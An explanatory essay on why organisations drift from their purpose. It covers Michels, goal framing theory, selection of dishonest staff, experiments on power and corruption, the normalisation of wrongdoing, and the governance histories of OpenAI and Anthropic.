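Other studies have found mixed results. In *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman examined local unions in northern California that had settled into looking after their existing members and then returned to recruiting and protest. The branches that fully revived had usually gone through a crisis, then gained new staff from other social movements and come under pressure from the national union. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested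 Michels's law on 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write together. As the wikis grew, they appointed fewer new administrators, and the existing ones increasingly used their powers against other people's contributions. These administrators had no salaries to protect, so Michels may have put too much weight on money.

An organisation can keep its purpose under entrenched leaders, and the members of a democratic one can vote to abandon theirs. A change of purpose is not always a loss. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that David Sills studied in *The Volunteers* (1957), paid for the research that led to the first successful polio vaccine in 1955. It then had many volunteers and no disease to fight, so in 1958 it took up birth defects. The charity was plainly acting partly to keep itself going, but the change did not leave anyone with polio worse off.

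### Decay without an outside shock

Michels, Merton and Selznick mostly explain what replaces an organisation's original purpose. In *How Institutions Decay*, Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek ask why members stop caring about that purpose, even when the budget, the formal rules and the leaders' powers stay the same. They call an institution strong if its members are more motivated to follow its rules than they currently need to be. Decay can therefore begin long before anyone breaks a rule. A nurse who would once have checked every patient's medicines, however hard that was, may now check them only because it is easy. If so, her hospital will not notice the change until it gets busy and she starts skipping checks.

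Their explanation relies on goal framing theory, which the sociologist Siegwart Lindenberg and his colleagues developed. It distinguishes three frames of mind in which people act:

- In the hedonic frame, people want to feel better now, for example by avoiding effort or having fun.
- In the gain frame, they want to improve their resources, such as money or status, over a longer period.
- In the normative frame, they want to do the right thing.

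According to the theory, one frame dominates a person's attention at any moment, while the others strengthen or weaken it from the background. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home may think mainly about whether the patient is ready. If her manager has just reminded her that the hospital loses money on long stays, she may think more about freeing the bed. Other people's behaviour is an especially powerful cue. Seeing colleagues take trouble over patients strengthens the normative frame, and seeing them cut corners weakens it.

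Herzog and colleagues hold that the normative frame is the weakest of the three. The hedonic frame is closely tied to immediate needs and requires no support. People can pursue long-term gain only with some help from institutions, such as secure property rights. To keep acting on norms, they need continual reminders, above all the example and approval of others. Without these, they tend to give less weight to doing the right thing. Because colleagues watch each other more than they discuss what they see, one person's slackness can lower the standard everyone considers normal.

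Decay can start when members stop believing in the organisation's goals. In one of Herzog and colleagues' examples, the employees of a small marketing company greatly admired its chief executive, who talked of equality, openness and "family". They worked long hours without extra pay. He then decided to expand the company, and over three years it grew from 12 employees with 300 projects a year to just over 30 with 770. Both figures work out at about 25 projects per employee, so the employees were probably not objecting to a heavier workload. They thought he had put money before the company's values. Over the next four years they interpreted eight more incidents as hypocrisy, and they stopped asking him to explain himself.

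Members can also lose the will to pursue goals they still believe in, because they are exhausted, feel unfairly treated or think the goals are out of reach. At a centre for victims of sexual assault and domestic violence, volunteers still supported the work but left because it was making them feel worse, when they had expected to feel good about themselves. The centre had expected them to cope alone with pain and self-doubt.

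In the third form, rewards or targets draw people's attention to something else. Staff whose managers count the cases they close may start to close the easy ones, or to count one case as two. Herzog and colleagues cite Enron, where employees under constant pressure to increase earnings booked them before the company had made them, and came to see this as recording a sure thing early. They also cite a more systematic study in which Dutch auditors said whether they would accept various imaginary clients. Auditors whose firms based promotion on revenue rather than seniority were more likely to accept a risky client, against professional standards. The firms may have attracted different kinds of people, so the promotion rules may not explain the whole difference.

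The best-known psychology experiments supporting the theory are in *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008), by Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg. They hung flyers on bicycles parked in an alley in Groningen. When the alley wall was clean, 33 per cent of the cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground, compared with 69 per cent when it was covered in graffiti. In another experiment, they left an envelope containing a visible five-euro note sticking out of a postbox. The share of passers-by who stole it rose from 13 to 27 per cent when the postbox had graffiti on it. *Disorder, Social Capital, and Norm Violation* (2015), by Keuschnigg and Wolbring, also found that disorder encourages people to break other norms, but only when little is at stake.

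These experiments support the claim that surroundings affect whether people follow norms. They provide much less evidence that the normative frame is generally the weakest, which is closer to an assumption of the theory. Even next to the graffiti, about three-quarters of passers-by left the money alone. The experiments also didn't track the same people over years, as a test of a theory of decay would need to do.

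The case studies don't settle the matter, because Herzog and colleagues use them as illustrations. In 38 Dutch public and semi-public organisations whose management had declined, for instance, internal checks had nearly always been missing, weak or sidelined, and this was more likely the longer the director had been in office. At the housing corporation Rochdale, a director of 19 years had the organisation buy him a Maserati. But because these organisations had all declined, they can't show how many others kept a director for 19 years without harm. Several of the examples also start with a manager's decision, such as to grow or to reward revenue. Decay of this kind comes from inside the organisation but is hardly spontaneous, and a different decision might have prevented it.

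### Do movements bring about the opposite of what they want?

Richard Ngo, who has worked as a researcher at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, claims in *What just happened?* (2026) that people and movements often produce the opposite of their stated goals. He calls this pessimization.

Ngo suggests several ways a movement or organisation can end up working against its own aims. A movement that warns of a dangerous technology has to explain what the technology could do, and some listeners will want to build it. Opponents can also use a movement's arguments against it. If campaigners argue for universities on the grounds that graduates become more progressive, conservatives have a new reason to cut their funding. A movement may also resist its own success, because its members owe their friends, income and status to the problem they are fighting. Ngo sees environmentalists' opposition to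 nuclear power as an example. In some organisations, he thinks, people rise by showing that they are powerful enough to defy the organisation's official values.

Critics of the idea reply that it gives a dramatic name to ordinary failure. Activists usually take on problems that strong forces keep in place, so they often lose, and when a problem gets worse, the people working on it look responsible. Activists also make mistakes, and opportunists borrow their language. The Bolsheviks overthrew one tyranny and created another, but they did so in a country where autocracy was hard to escape, and with mistaken ideas about economics and power. These critics would judge a movement against what would have happened without it, or with another in its place, not against an imaginary movement that made no mistakes.

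The critics are right that anyone who starts from a list of notorious failures will find that movements backfire. A fair test would use a list drawn up before anyone knew the movements' outcomes, and it would include the campaigns against slavery and smallpox. The polio charity is also a counterexample to the idea that organisations fear success, since it paid for the vaccine that ended its original work. But the two sides disagree less about the mechanisms than about how common they are and whether "pessimization" should cover them all. Both accounts include opportunists who borrow a movement's language. Both sides also worry that the word could become an easy accusation against anyone who tries something hard and fails.

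### OpenAI

Ngo's main example is a group of AI companies whose founders wanted to protect the public from the technology they were building. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. They said it would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that its main duty was to humanity. It worried that the final stage of developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, might become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if another careful project came close to building such AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

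In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit's board kept control. OpenAI said it did this because it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff. It had hoped to raise $1 billion in donations but had received about $130 million. The bargain resembles the Tennessee Valley Authority's, because OpenAI could not do its work without support from people who had interests of their own.

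OpenAI's board tried to use its control on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. Its stated reason, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not have kept the company together afterwards.

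This episode is an imperfect example of money defeating the mission, though people often cite it as one. The directors explained themselves poorly, and an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust. By OpenAI's account, the review did not find that concerns about product safety had caused the dismissal. Employees may have believed Altman was better for the mission than the board was, but they were also about to sell some of their shares at a high price.

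OpenAI later proposed to release the company from the non-profit's control. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different restructuring in October. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint the directors. The restructuring also removed the limits on investors' returns. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, though Altman said in September that it had delayed the listing.

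OpenAI has clearly given up its freedom from the need to make money. It is harder to judge whether it has abandoned its wider purpose, because almost anything a successful AI company does could be described as a benefit to humanity. Its defenders can argue that a laboratory without money would have built nothing and influenced nobody. But the charter was more specific about the danger of a race. NPR reported that in late 2026 Altman described the rivalry between the leading companies as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing.

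### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, promising to put safety first. It was a public benefit corporation from the start, and its charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In 2023 it gave a special class of shares to the new Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to have the right incentives when their decisions would have consequences far beyond Anthropic.

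For years, outsiders could not check how much power Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised Anthropic early on for not publishing the agreement governing the Trust, so nobody could tell how easily shareholders could change it. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the agreement was still private in October 2026. The Trust could then elect four of the seven directors, but it had left one of its seats vacant since May. If the board tied, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote.

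Anthropic revealed more when it filed for a stock market listing that October. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, describes how the company fills the board's seats after the listing:

| Directors | Who chooses them |
|---|---|
| Three | The Trust |
| Three | The other shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes |
| One | The Trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must agree |

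The seventh director could break a tie, so the Trust has a majority only if the founders accept its candidate. The Trust also can't make everyday decisions. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, pointed out to Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the company have to go to the effort of removing directors, and may not be able to remove a majority.

The founders can dissolve the Trust. According to NPR, this requires the agreement of all seven and a majority vote of the shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, described to NPR how this might happen in a dispute over whether to delay a powerful model for more tests. The need for unanimity is still a real protection, since any one founder can refuse and keep the Trust in place. But this safeguard against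 the founders depends partly on their own character.

Whether an organisation keeps its purpose also depends on its staff, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expected such sums to affect the company's culture. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens the suspicion that they want it for themselves, but they still have a reason to want the share price to rise, because they would have more to donate.

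Amodei defends the company's course as a "middle way". He argues that if careful people refuse to build advanced AI, humanity loses its benefits or authoritarian states get it first, while building it too fast is reckless. On the day of the listing he promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to commercial or political pressure. Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down both the dangers and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company will slow the most advanced development only if the rest of the industry does too. These positions may be compatible, because a company can delay a model it considers unsafe without agreeing to fall behind its rivals in general, but investors will find out which matters more to Anthropic when a delay becomes expensive.

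### Did the people who feared AI speed it up?

Ngo argues that the companies' alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, repeatedly found reasons to make AI more powerful. In 2019 Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted a larger language model partly so that people could have a meaningful conversation with it about human values. Other researchers there developed a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, as a first step towards supervising more advanced systems. Some joined a project that let models search the web, arguing that this would make the models more honest. ChatGPT grew out of this work, and its launch in 2022 brought many billions of dollars into the field.

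The same thing happened elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and helped convince it to build large language models. Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose language assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo finds this absurd, because the researchers were creating the system they then had to make safe.

Many of these people thought that someone else would do the work if they didn't. Ngo replies that the most likely "someone else" was another researcher who had the same fears and made the same excuse. Some also argued that progress now would prevent a more sudden and dangerous jump later. He points out that people used this argument to justify faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, which left little to slow AI down. As with Parfit's parents, choices that each looked reasonable may have added up to a result that none of these people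 wanted.

Some of this history is disputed. Paul Christiano, who led much of the work on human ratings, thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without it. Ngo disagrees, partly because OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a small model trained with ratings to those of a model more than 100 times larger trained without them. He also reports that Christiano opposed building larger models so quickly. Ngo is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He concludes that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that fails to hold them to account.

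His explanation is not that these were bad people. He thinks alignment researchers consider their effect on the world more seriously than any other group of their size. But they wanted to do something important, the important jobs came with money and prestige, and they were reluctant to criticise powerful colleagues. One researcher who replied to the essay said that his own group had avoided work that would make models more capable, and had then struggled to keep staff and attract funding. Nobody gets credit for a step they did not take. In his experience, few people knowingly choose money over conscience; their beliefs shift until the rewarding choice also seems to be the right one. This resembles what Herzog and colleagues describe, except that here the normative frame never seems to leave the foreground. (A later section discusses how a good cause can be used to excuse wrongdoing.)

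Mikhail Samin's *Anthropic is untrustworthy* (2025) makes the harsher accusation that the company's leaders have been misleading and deceptive. He argues that they let early investors and employees believe Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, then advanced it, and that they lobbied to weaken regulation. Some readers objected that he did not distinguish deceit from a change of mind. The leaders of a young company in a fast-moving field will sometimes have good reasons to change their plans, but outsiders can rarely tell this from deceit unless the company has written down what it promised and why. Ngo therefore suggests that people should state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and announce when those beliefs change.

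There is also evidence that these companies have not simply drifted into seeking profit. Ngo credits Anthropic for holding back its model Claude when it could have released it before ChatGPT. ChatGPT then grew faster than any previous product, so Anthropic probably lost customers by waiting. But it released Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

Ngo also thinks that standing up to powerful people when few others do is much better evidence of integrity than giving money to charity. He finds few clear examples of this, but he counts the OpenAI board and Anthropic's stand against the Trump administration to some extent.

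## Who joins, who rises, and what does power do to them?

Selection is the effect on an organisation's character of who joins, who wins promotion and who leaves. It can make an organisation worse, for example by making it less honest, even if no individual in it gets worse. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 left OpenAI's board soon afterwards. Such turnover can change a board's view without any director changing their mind.

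### How an organisation changes when its members do not

The American psychologist Benjamin Schneider described this process in *The People Make the Place* (1987). People apply to organisations that seem to suit them (attraction), employers hire the applicants who seem to fit (selection, in a narrower sense), and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave (attrition). As the cycle repeats, the staff become more alike. Schneider was not writing about corruption, but his cycle applies to honesty if honest people dislike working among cheats. A saleswoman who won't mislead customers earns less commission than colleagues who will, and may start looking for another job.

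Suppose a firm has 900 honest employees and 100 dishonest ones, and nobody's honesty ever changes. Each year 12 per cent of the honest employees and 8 per cent of the dishonest ones leave. In the first year the firm loses 108 honest people and 8 dishonest ones, and replaces them all. The long-run result depends on where the replacements come from.

| Years | Dishonest share if 10 per cent of recruits are always dishonest | Dishonest share if recruits resemble the remaining staff |
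|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 13% | 15% |
| 25 | 14% | 25% |
| 50 | 14% | 51% |

If the firm recruits from the general population, each new intake dilutes the dishonest group, and its share levels off at about 14 per cent. But if the firm attracts and hires people like those it already has, the dishonest share keeps rising. Differences in who leaves therefore do limited harm unless they also affect who applies.

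Promotion can do more damage than departures. Suppose that dishonest managers are one and a half times as likely as honest ones to win each promotion, perhaps because they exaggerate their results. If 10 per cent of junior managers are dishonest, 27 per cent of those promoted three times will be dishonest. In the firm described above, even promotion by length of service would favour dishonest employees, because they stay longer. They would make up 21 per cent of employees with twenty years' service, up from 10 per cent when that group was hired.

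There is less evidence about who rises. In *Narcissism and Leadership* (2015), Emily Grijalva and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that narcissistic people were more likely to become leaders, largely because they were more outgoing, but were not generally better at leading. But narcissism is not the same as dishonesty.

### Who wants a government job?

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2014, final version 2017), Hanna and Wang tested whether dishonest people are drawn to government work in India. They recruited 669 final-year students from seven universities in Bangalore. Each student privately rolled a die 42 times and wrote down the results, earning half a rupee for every point. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but honest rolls total 147 points on average and have only about a 1 per cent chance of reaching 173. About a third of the students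 reported 173 or more.

Students who reported higher scores were more likely to want a government job. Those whose scores were one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely scores vary) were 4.2 percentage points more likely to prefer one. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity were also more likely to want a government job. How students behaved in a game where they could lie to one another for money did not predict their preferences, so the result may depend on the kind of dishonesty.

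Students who cheat at dice would not necessarily be corrupt as officials, so Hanna and Wang gave the dice task to 165 government nurses. They rewarded the nurses with sweets because they could not pay officials in cash. Inspectors had made surprise visits to the nurses' clinics over two years and recorded who was missing. Nurses with above-median dice scores were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be absent while drawing their pay. Their scores did not predict whether the doctor at the same clinic turned up, which suggests that the task measured something about the nurse, not just how badly the clinic was run. Survey questions about bribery did not predict absence.

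Nurses who had worked longer for the government also had higher dice scores. This fits the example of the firm if honest nurses leave sooner. But the nurses may instead have become less honest over time, or the government may have hired differently in the past. A test taken only once cannot distinguish these explanations.

Hanna and Wang also asked whether competitive exams make matters worse. In their simplest model, a person applies for a government job if

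*k + g(P, C) > f(A)*

Here *k* is government pay, which is the same for everyone, and *f(A)* is the private salary the person could earn, which rises with ability *A*. The term *g(P, C)* is what else the person gets from the job, from serving the public (*P*) or cheating (*C*). Able people give up a larger private salary, so they should apply only if they are unusually public-spirited or expect to gain an unusual amount from corruption. An exam that picks the ablest applicants could then pick the most corrupt, but Hanna and Wang found that choosing able applicants would leave the average level of dishonesty unchanged. This is possibly because able people also find the exam easier to prepare for, which gives them another reason to apply.

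Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite pattern in Denmark, which regularly ranks among the least corrupt countries. They tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen, many of whom would go on to work for the state. In each of 40 rounds, a student thought of a number, watched a die roll on a screen and reported the number they had thought of. Each reported number that matched the roll earned 2 kroner, about 33 US cents.

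An honest student wins a sixth of the rounds on average. A student who lies in a share *θ* of the rounds wins all of those and a sixth of the rest, so if *w* is the share of rounds won, the estimate is

*θ = 6/5 × (w − 1/6)*

A student who wins 20 rounds out of 40, for example, has an estimated cheating rate of 40 per cent. Students who ranked public administration among their two favourite careers cheated 36 per cent of the time on average, and the others 46 per cent. By the end of 2017, 155 of the participants had graduated and found jobs. Those who had entered public administration differed from the rest by about the same amount, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

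Money seems to be part of the explanation. Danish graduates in these subjects start on about 5,000 kroner a month more in the private sector, and the students who cared most about pay cheated more. Differences in generosity and in how much students cared about pay accounted for about 30 per cent of the gap in cheating. Barfort and colleagues also asked the students which sector they would choose at various imaginary wages. When private employers paid 20,000 kroner a month more, students who still chose government cheated 31 per cent of the time, and the others 43 per cent. When government paid at least 10,000 kroner more, those who chose it cheated more than those who did not. Higher pay is a common remedy for corruption, but these answers suggest that it could attract less honest applicants. It might still reduce corruption overall, because well-paid officials lose more if they are dismissed.

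### Could selection keep both countries as they are?

Who applies for government jobs could help explain why corruption persists in some countries and honesty in others. Where officials often take bribes, people willing to take them have an extra reason to apply, and once in office they keep bribery common for the next generation. Where bribes are rare, people who mainly want money work elsewhere, which helps keep bribes rare. Barfort and colleagues suggest that Denmark may be benefiting from such a "virtuous cycle".

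Neither study tests the whole cycle, because neither varied how corrupt the students believed the government to be. Pay may explain much of the contrast, since government jobs pay more than private ones in many developing countries but less in Denmark. Other results from corrupt countries are mixed. A smaller Indian study had a similar result to Hanna and Wang's, but a study of 60 Indonesian students found no link between taking part in bribery in a game and wanting a government job.

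Danes may not be especially honest to begin with, either. On average, the Danish students in these two studies took about two-fifths of the extra money they could have earned by lying, and the Indian students took about a fifth. We can't use these figures to rank the two countries, because the tasks were different and it may be easier to misreport a guess than a die roll. But even the students who wanted to join the world's least corrupt civil service cheated more than a third of the time when nobody could catch them. If they behave better in office, the way the Danish state supervises its officials is probably part of the reason.

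### When problem staff leave

Departures can also improve an organisation. American financial advisers have public disciplinary records, so researchers can follow them from firm to firm. In *Misconduct Synergies*, Tookes and Yimfor (2025) found that new reports of misconduct fell by 17 to 22 per cent after advisory firms merged. According to *Employee Misconduct Declines Post-Merger*, a trade-press article about the research, they compared the three years before and after each of 510 mergers between 2011 and 2020.

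The main reason was that advisers with bad records left the firms that had been bought. In a 2021 draft, Tookes and Yimfor calculated what would have happened if everyone who left but stayed in the industry had remained at the merged firm. Misconduct would have stayed level or even risen. Before a merger, advisers at the acquired firms were not noticeably more likely to leave if they had a record of misconduct, but afterwards they were. The draft covered fewer mergers and estimated a larger fall, of 25 to 34 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. (A later section discusses how colleagues at merged firms influence one another.)

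Both buyers and targets had better records than the average firm before they merged, and the cleaner buyers tended to choose cleaner targets, so this was not a case of good firms buying bad ones and cleaning them up. These results may not tell us much about what a merger would do for a thoroughly corrupt firm.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7 per cent of American advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct kept their jobs. Many of the others found work elsewhere in the industry, and they tended to join firms whose staff also had records. One firm could therefore improve while clients elsewhere got worse advice. We would expect this sorting from Schneider's cycle. It can produce some very honest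 firms and some very dishonest ones without changing the total number of dishonest advisers.

### Does power change people or reveal them?

All these examples treat honesty as fixed, but a person who was honest when hired may behave differently once in charge. Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian, gave the best-known statement of this view in an 1887 letter to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who had written a history of the papacy. Acton thought the book too forgiving of popes who had persecuted heretics, and argued that historians should judge powerful men more strictly than others. "Power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely," he wrote, adding that great men are almost always bad men. History alone can't show that power made them bad, because bad men may also be better at gaining power.

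An experiment can separate these explanations by giving power to people at random. In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 students manage fictitious workers whom they believed to be real. Half could raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or dismiss them, while the others could only use persuasion. The managers with more power tried to influence the workers more often, rated their work lower and preferred to keep more distance from them. They also tended to credit their own control for the workers' efforts. The study was very small and measured attitudes more than corruption. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review by Rachel Sturm and John Antonakis, accepts that power usually brings a sense of entitlement but notes that its effects are not always bad.

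In the first experiment of *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) appointed 162 Swiss business students as leaders and had them divide real money with either one or three anonymous followers in the same room. A leader could keep the standard division, share more equally, or gain 50 points while the followers lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 points and took 180 from the followers. Leaders with more followers or more options were more likely to make a selfish choice.

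Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, repeated this design with 149 leaders at another European university. The first column below gives the probabilities Bendahan and colleagues estimated, and the second gives the shares of leaders who chose selfishly in the later experiment.

| Leader's situation | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
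| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

The extra option made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but the extra followers did so only in the first. Even the effect of the extra option was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included leaders from very small groups, who could have worked out which of the others were their followers. The researchers suggest that leaders may be less selfish when they know whom their choice will affect.

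Whether the extra option changed anyone is also debatable. It tripled what a leader could gain, so it may have tempted people who would not cheat for 50 points but would for 150. The extra followers raise a similar problem. Three followers shared the same loss of 60 points, so a leader could take the money knowing that each of them lost only 20.

A second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues comes closer to Acton's claim. Before anyone knew who would lead, participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 per cent chose the selfish option. The researchers announced this result and had 168 leaders make 15 decisions. They gave 72 of these leaders, chosen at random, two more followers after the fifth decision and access to the most selfish option after the tenth. Of the leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 81 per cent of those with extra power chose selfishly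 at least once in the last ten decisions, compared with 53 per cent of the others.

Leaders who scored higher for honesty on a personality test were less selfish at the start. Bendahan and colleagues had expected honesty also to protect them from the effect of power, but found no sign that it did. With 168 leaders, they could have missed a modest effect. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone, though it also affected those with less.

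DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measured moral identity, which is how important being moral is to a person's sense of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity behaved more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one behaved less selfishly. On this account, power frees people to act on the values they already have, so giving power to good people could make them behave better.

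This disagreement matters for anyone who hopes to keep an institution good by choosing its leaders well. But the two sets of experiments measured different things, since an honest person need not think of honesty as central to who they are. They also used different kinds of power. In the laboratory, DeCelles and colleagues had people write about a time when they had felt powerful, whereas Bendahan's leaders controlled other people's money. Giurge and colleagues warn that participants who recall having power may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. The experiments with real control are therefore better evidence about leaders, even if the sums were small.

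At least one important recall experiment has also replicated poorly. In the original, people who had recalled having power were worse at seeing another person's point of view. When Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated it with a far larger sample for *Many Labs 3* (2016), they found almost no effect. Michael Schaerer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that many studies compare powerful people with powerless ones and include no neutral group, so any difference could come from the effects of powerlessness. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* presents evidence that people with less power tell more lies to make themselves look good.

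The claim that power makes people more selfish in general is therefore weaker than it looked a decade ago. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that people take more for themselves when they have more freedom to do so, including some who had said they should not. To show that power had changed their character, researchers would have to take the power away and see whether they remained selfish.

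Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig compared the declared wealth of winners and runners-up in Indian state elections in *The Private Returns to Public Office* (2014). The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster, and the gap was larger for ministers and in more corrupt states. Both groups had sought office, so a difference in ambition is unlikely to explain the gap, but the runners-up might well have done the same if they had won.

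## How are honest newcomers brought to take part in wrongdoing?

Most people join an organisation near the bottom, with little power to abuse, and learn the job from their colleagues. If those colleagues are doing something wrong, a newcomer may learn that too. In *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003), the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand tried to explain how people who are honest in the rest of their lives can take part in corruption at work without feeling much conflict. They used the term normalisation for the process by which members come to take wrongdoing for granted and pass it on to newcomers.

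Their model has three parts. In institutionalisation, a corrupt act becomes part of the organisation's routine. In rationalisation, members learn to justify it. In socialisation, they teach newcomers to accept it and do it themselves. According to *Business As Usual*, an account of the research from the University of Arkansas, where Anand taught, lasting corruption needs all three. Without a routine, people would act corruptly only now and then. Without justifications, few groups would agree to join in, and without socialisation the corruption would end when the people who started it left.

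### How a first act becomes routine

Anand's example is a national pharmacy company in the United States. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, wrongly refused about 10 per cent of the company's claims and did not correct its mistakes. Instead of arguing, an official at the company decided to submit every tenth claim twice. He later moved to another firm, but the staff went on duplicating claims. The clerk who typed them in knew that she had to enter every tenth one again but not why, so her honesty could not have stopped her from helping to defraud the government.

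Ashforth and Anand think that people usually repeat a first corrupt act because it worked. People remember it as the answer to a problem and use it again when the problem returns. Their managers do not have to order it, since rewarding the results or ignoring the method is enough.

Suppose Ruth, an honest person, becomes a city building inspector. Twelve years earlier, during a bad backlog, an inspector approved a house he had not visited because a builder he trusted told him by phone that it was finished. The house was sound, and the builder sent him a case of whisky. Other inspectors began to do the same, and their managers were pleased that the backlog had gone. The office now expects 14 inspections a day, which nobody can manage without approving several by phone, and builders leave cash for whoever signs. The inspector who started this has retired. Ruth's new colleagues never had to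 decide whether to set up a corrupt system, because one already existed when they joined.

### What members tell themselves

Even when corruption has become routine, people often sense that something is wrong with it, and they deal with this discomfort by finding justifications. Ashforth and Anand took several of the justifications they describe from a 1957 article by Gresham Sykes and David Matza on how young offenders excuse their crimes.

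| Justification | What one of Ruth's colleagues might say |
|---|---|
| Legality | "Show me the rule that says I have to climb every staircase myself." |
| Denial of responsibility | "With 14 inspections a day, I don't have a choice." |
| Denial of injury | "None of these houses has ever fallen down." |
| Denial of the victim | "The city has underpaid us for years. It had this coming." |
| Social weighting | "You should see what they take in the planning department." |
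| Appeal to higher loyalties | "If I do every visit in person, the rest of the team gets my leftovers." |
| Metaphor of the ledger | "I worked all through Christmas for nothing, so I've earned this." |

Several of these may be true, which makes them more convincing. The daily list really is too long, and perhaps no house has fallen down yet. Managers in real scandals have given similar reasons. ESMT Berlin's *Beyond "bad apples" and "crooked executives"* quotes a manager at the German engineering company Siemens who had helped to pay bribes. "We did it for the company," he said, explaining that thousands of jobs had been at risk.

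It is less clear whether such justifications cause corruption or only follow it. Ashforth and Anand thought they could do both. Rabl and Kühlmann (2009), in *Why or why not?*, questioned this using a business simulation game in which university and high-school students could act corruptly. Afterwards, the students mostly justified what they had done by stressing their good intentions. If excuses only come afterwards, they can't explain why somebody takes a first bribe, though they may help to explain later ones. But the students had to think of their own excuses, whereas Ruth will hear her colleagues' excuses before she has done anything wrong.

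### Rewards, small steps and compromise

Ashforth and Anand describe three ways in which newcomers are drawn in. The first is co-optation, in which rewards change what a person believes. (Selznick used the word differently, for bringing outsiders into an organisation's decisions.) Ruth's colleagues are friendly, praise her when she works fast and share the builders' money with her, which gives her a reason to believe that phone approvals are harmless. Small rewards may work better than threats. Ruth could obey a threat of dismissal and still think the practice wrong, but if she seems to have chosen freely, she has to explain the choice to herself, which is easier if she decides that the practice is all right.

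The second is incrementalism, or small steps. In her first week, Ruth lets a builder buy her lunch. A month later she approves a garden wall by phone, then a porch, and by the end of the year a staircase. Each approval is only slightly worse than the one before, so refusing the next would almost mean admitting that the last one was wrong.

In the third, compromise, a person drifts into corruption while trying to solve some other problem, often in good faith. A family has sold its home and must move into a new one on Friday. On Thursday Ruth discovers that a colleague approved the new house without seeing it and forgot to file the report. If she tells anyone, the family will have nowhere to live for several weeks and her colleague may lose his job. She writes the report herself. She means to help, but she has falsified a safety record and would now find it awkward to complain if anyone else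 did the same.

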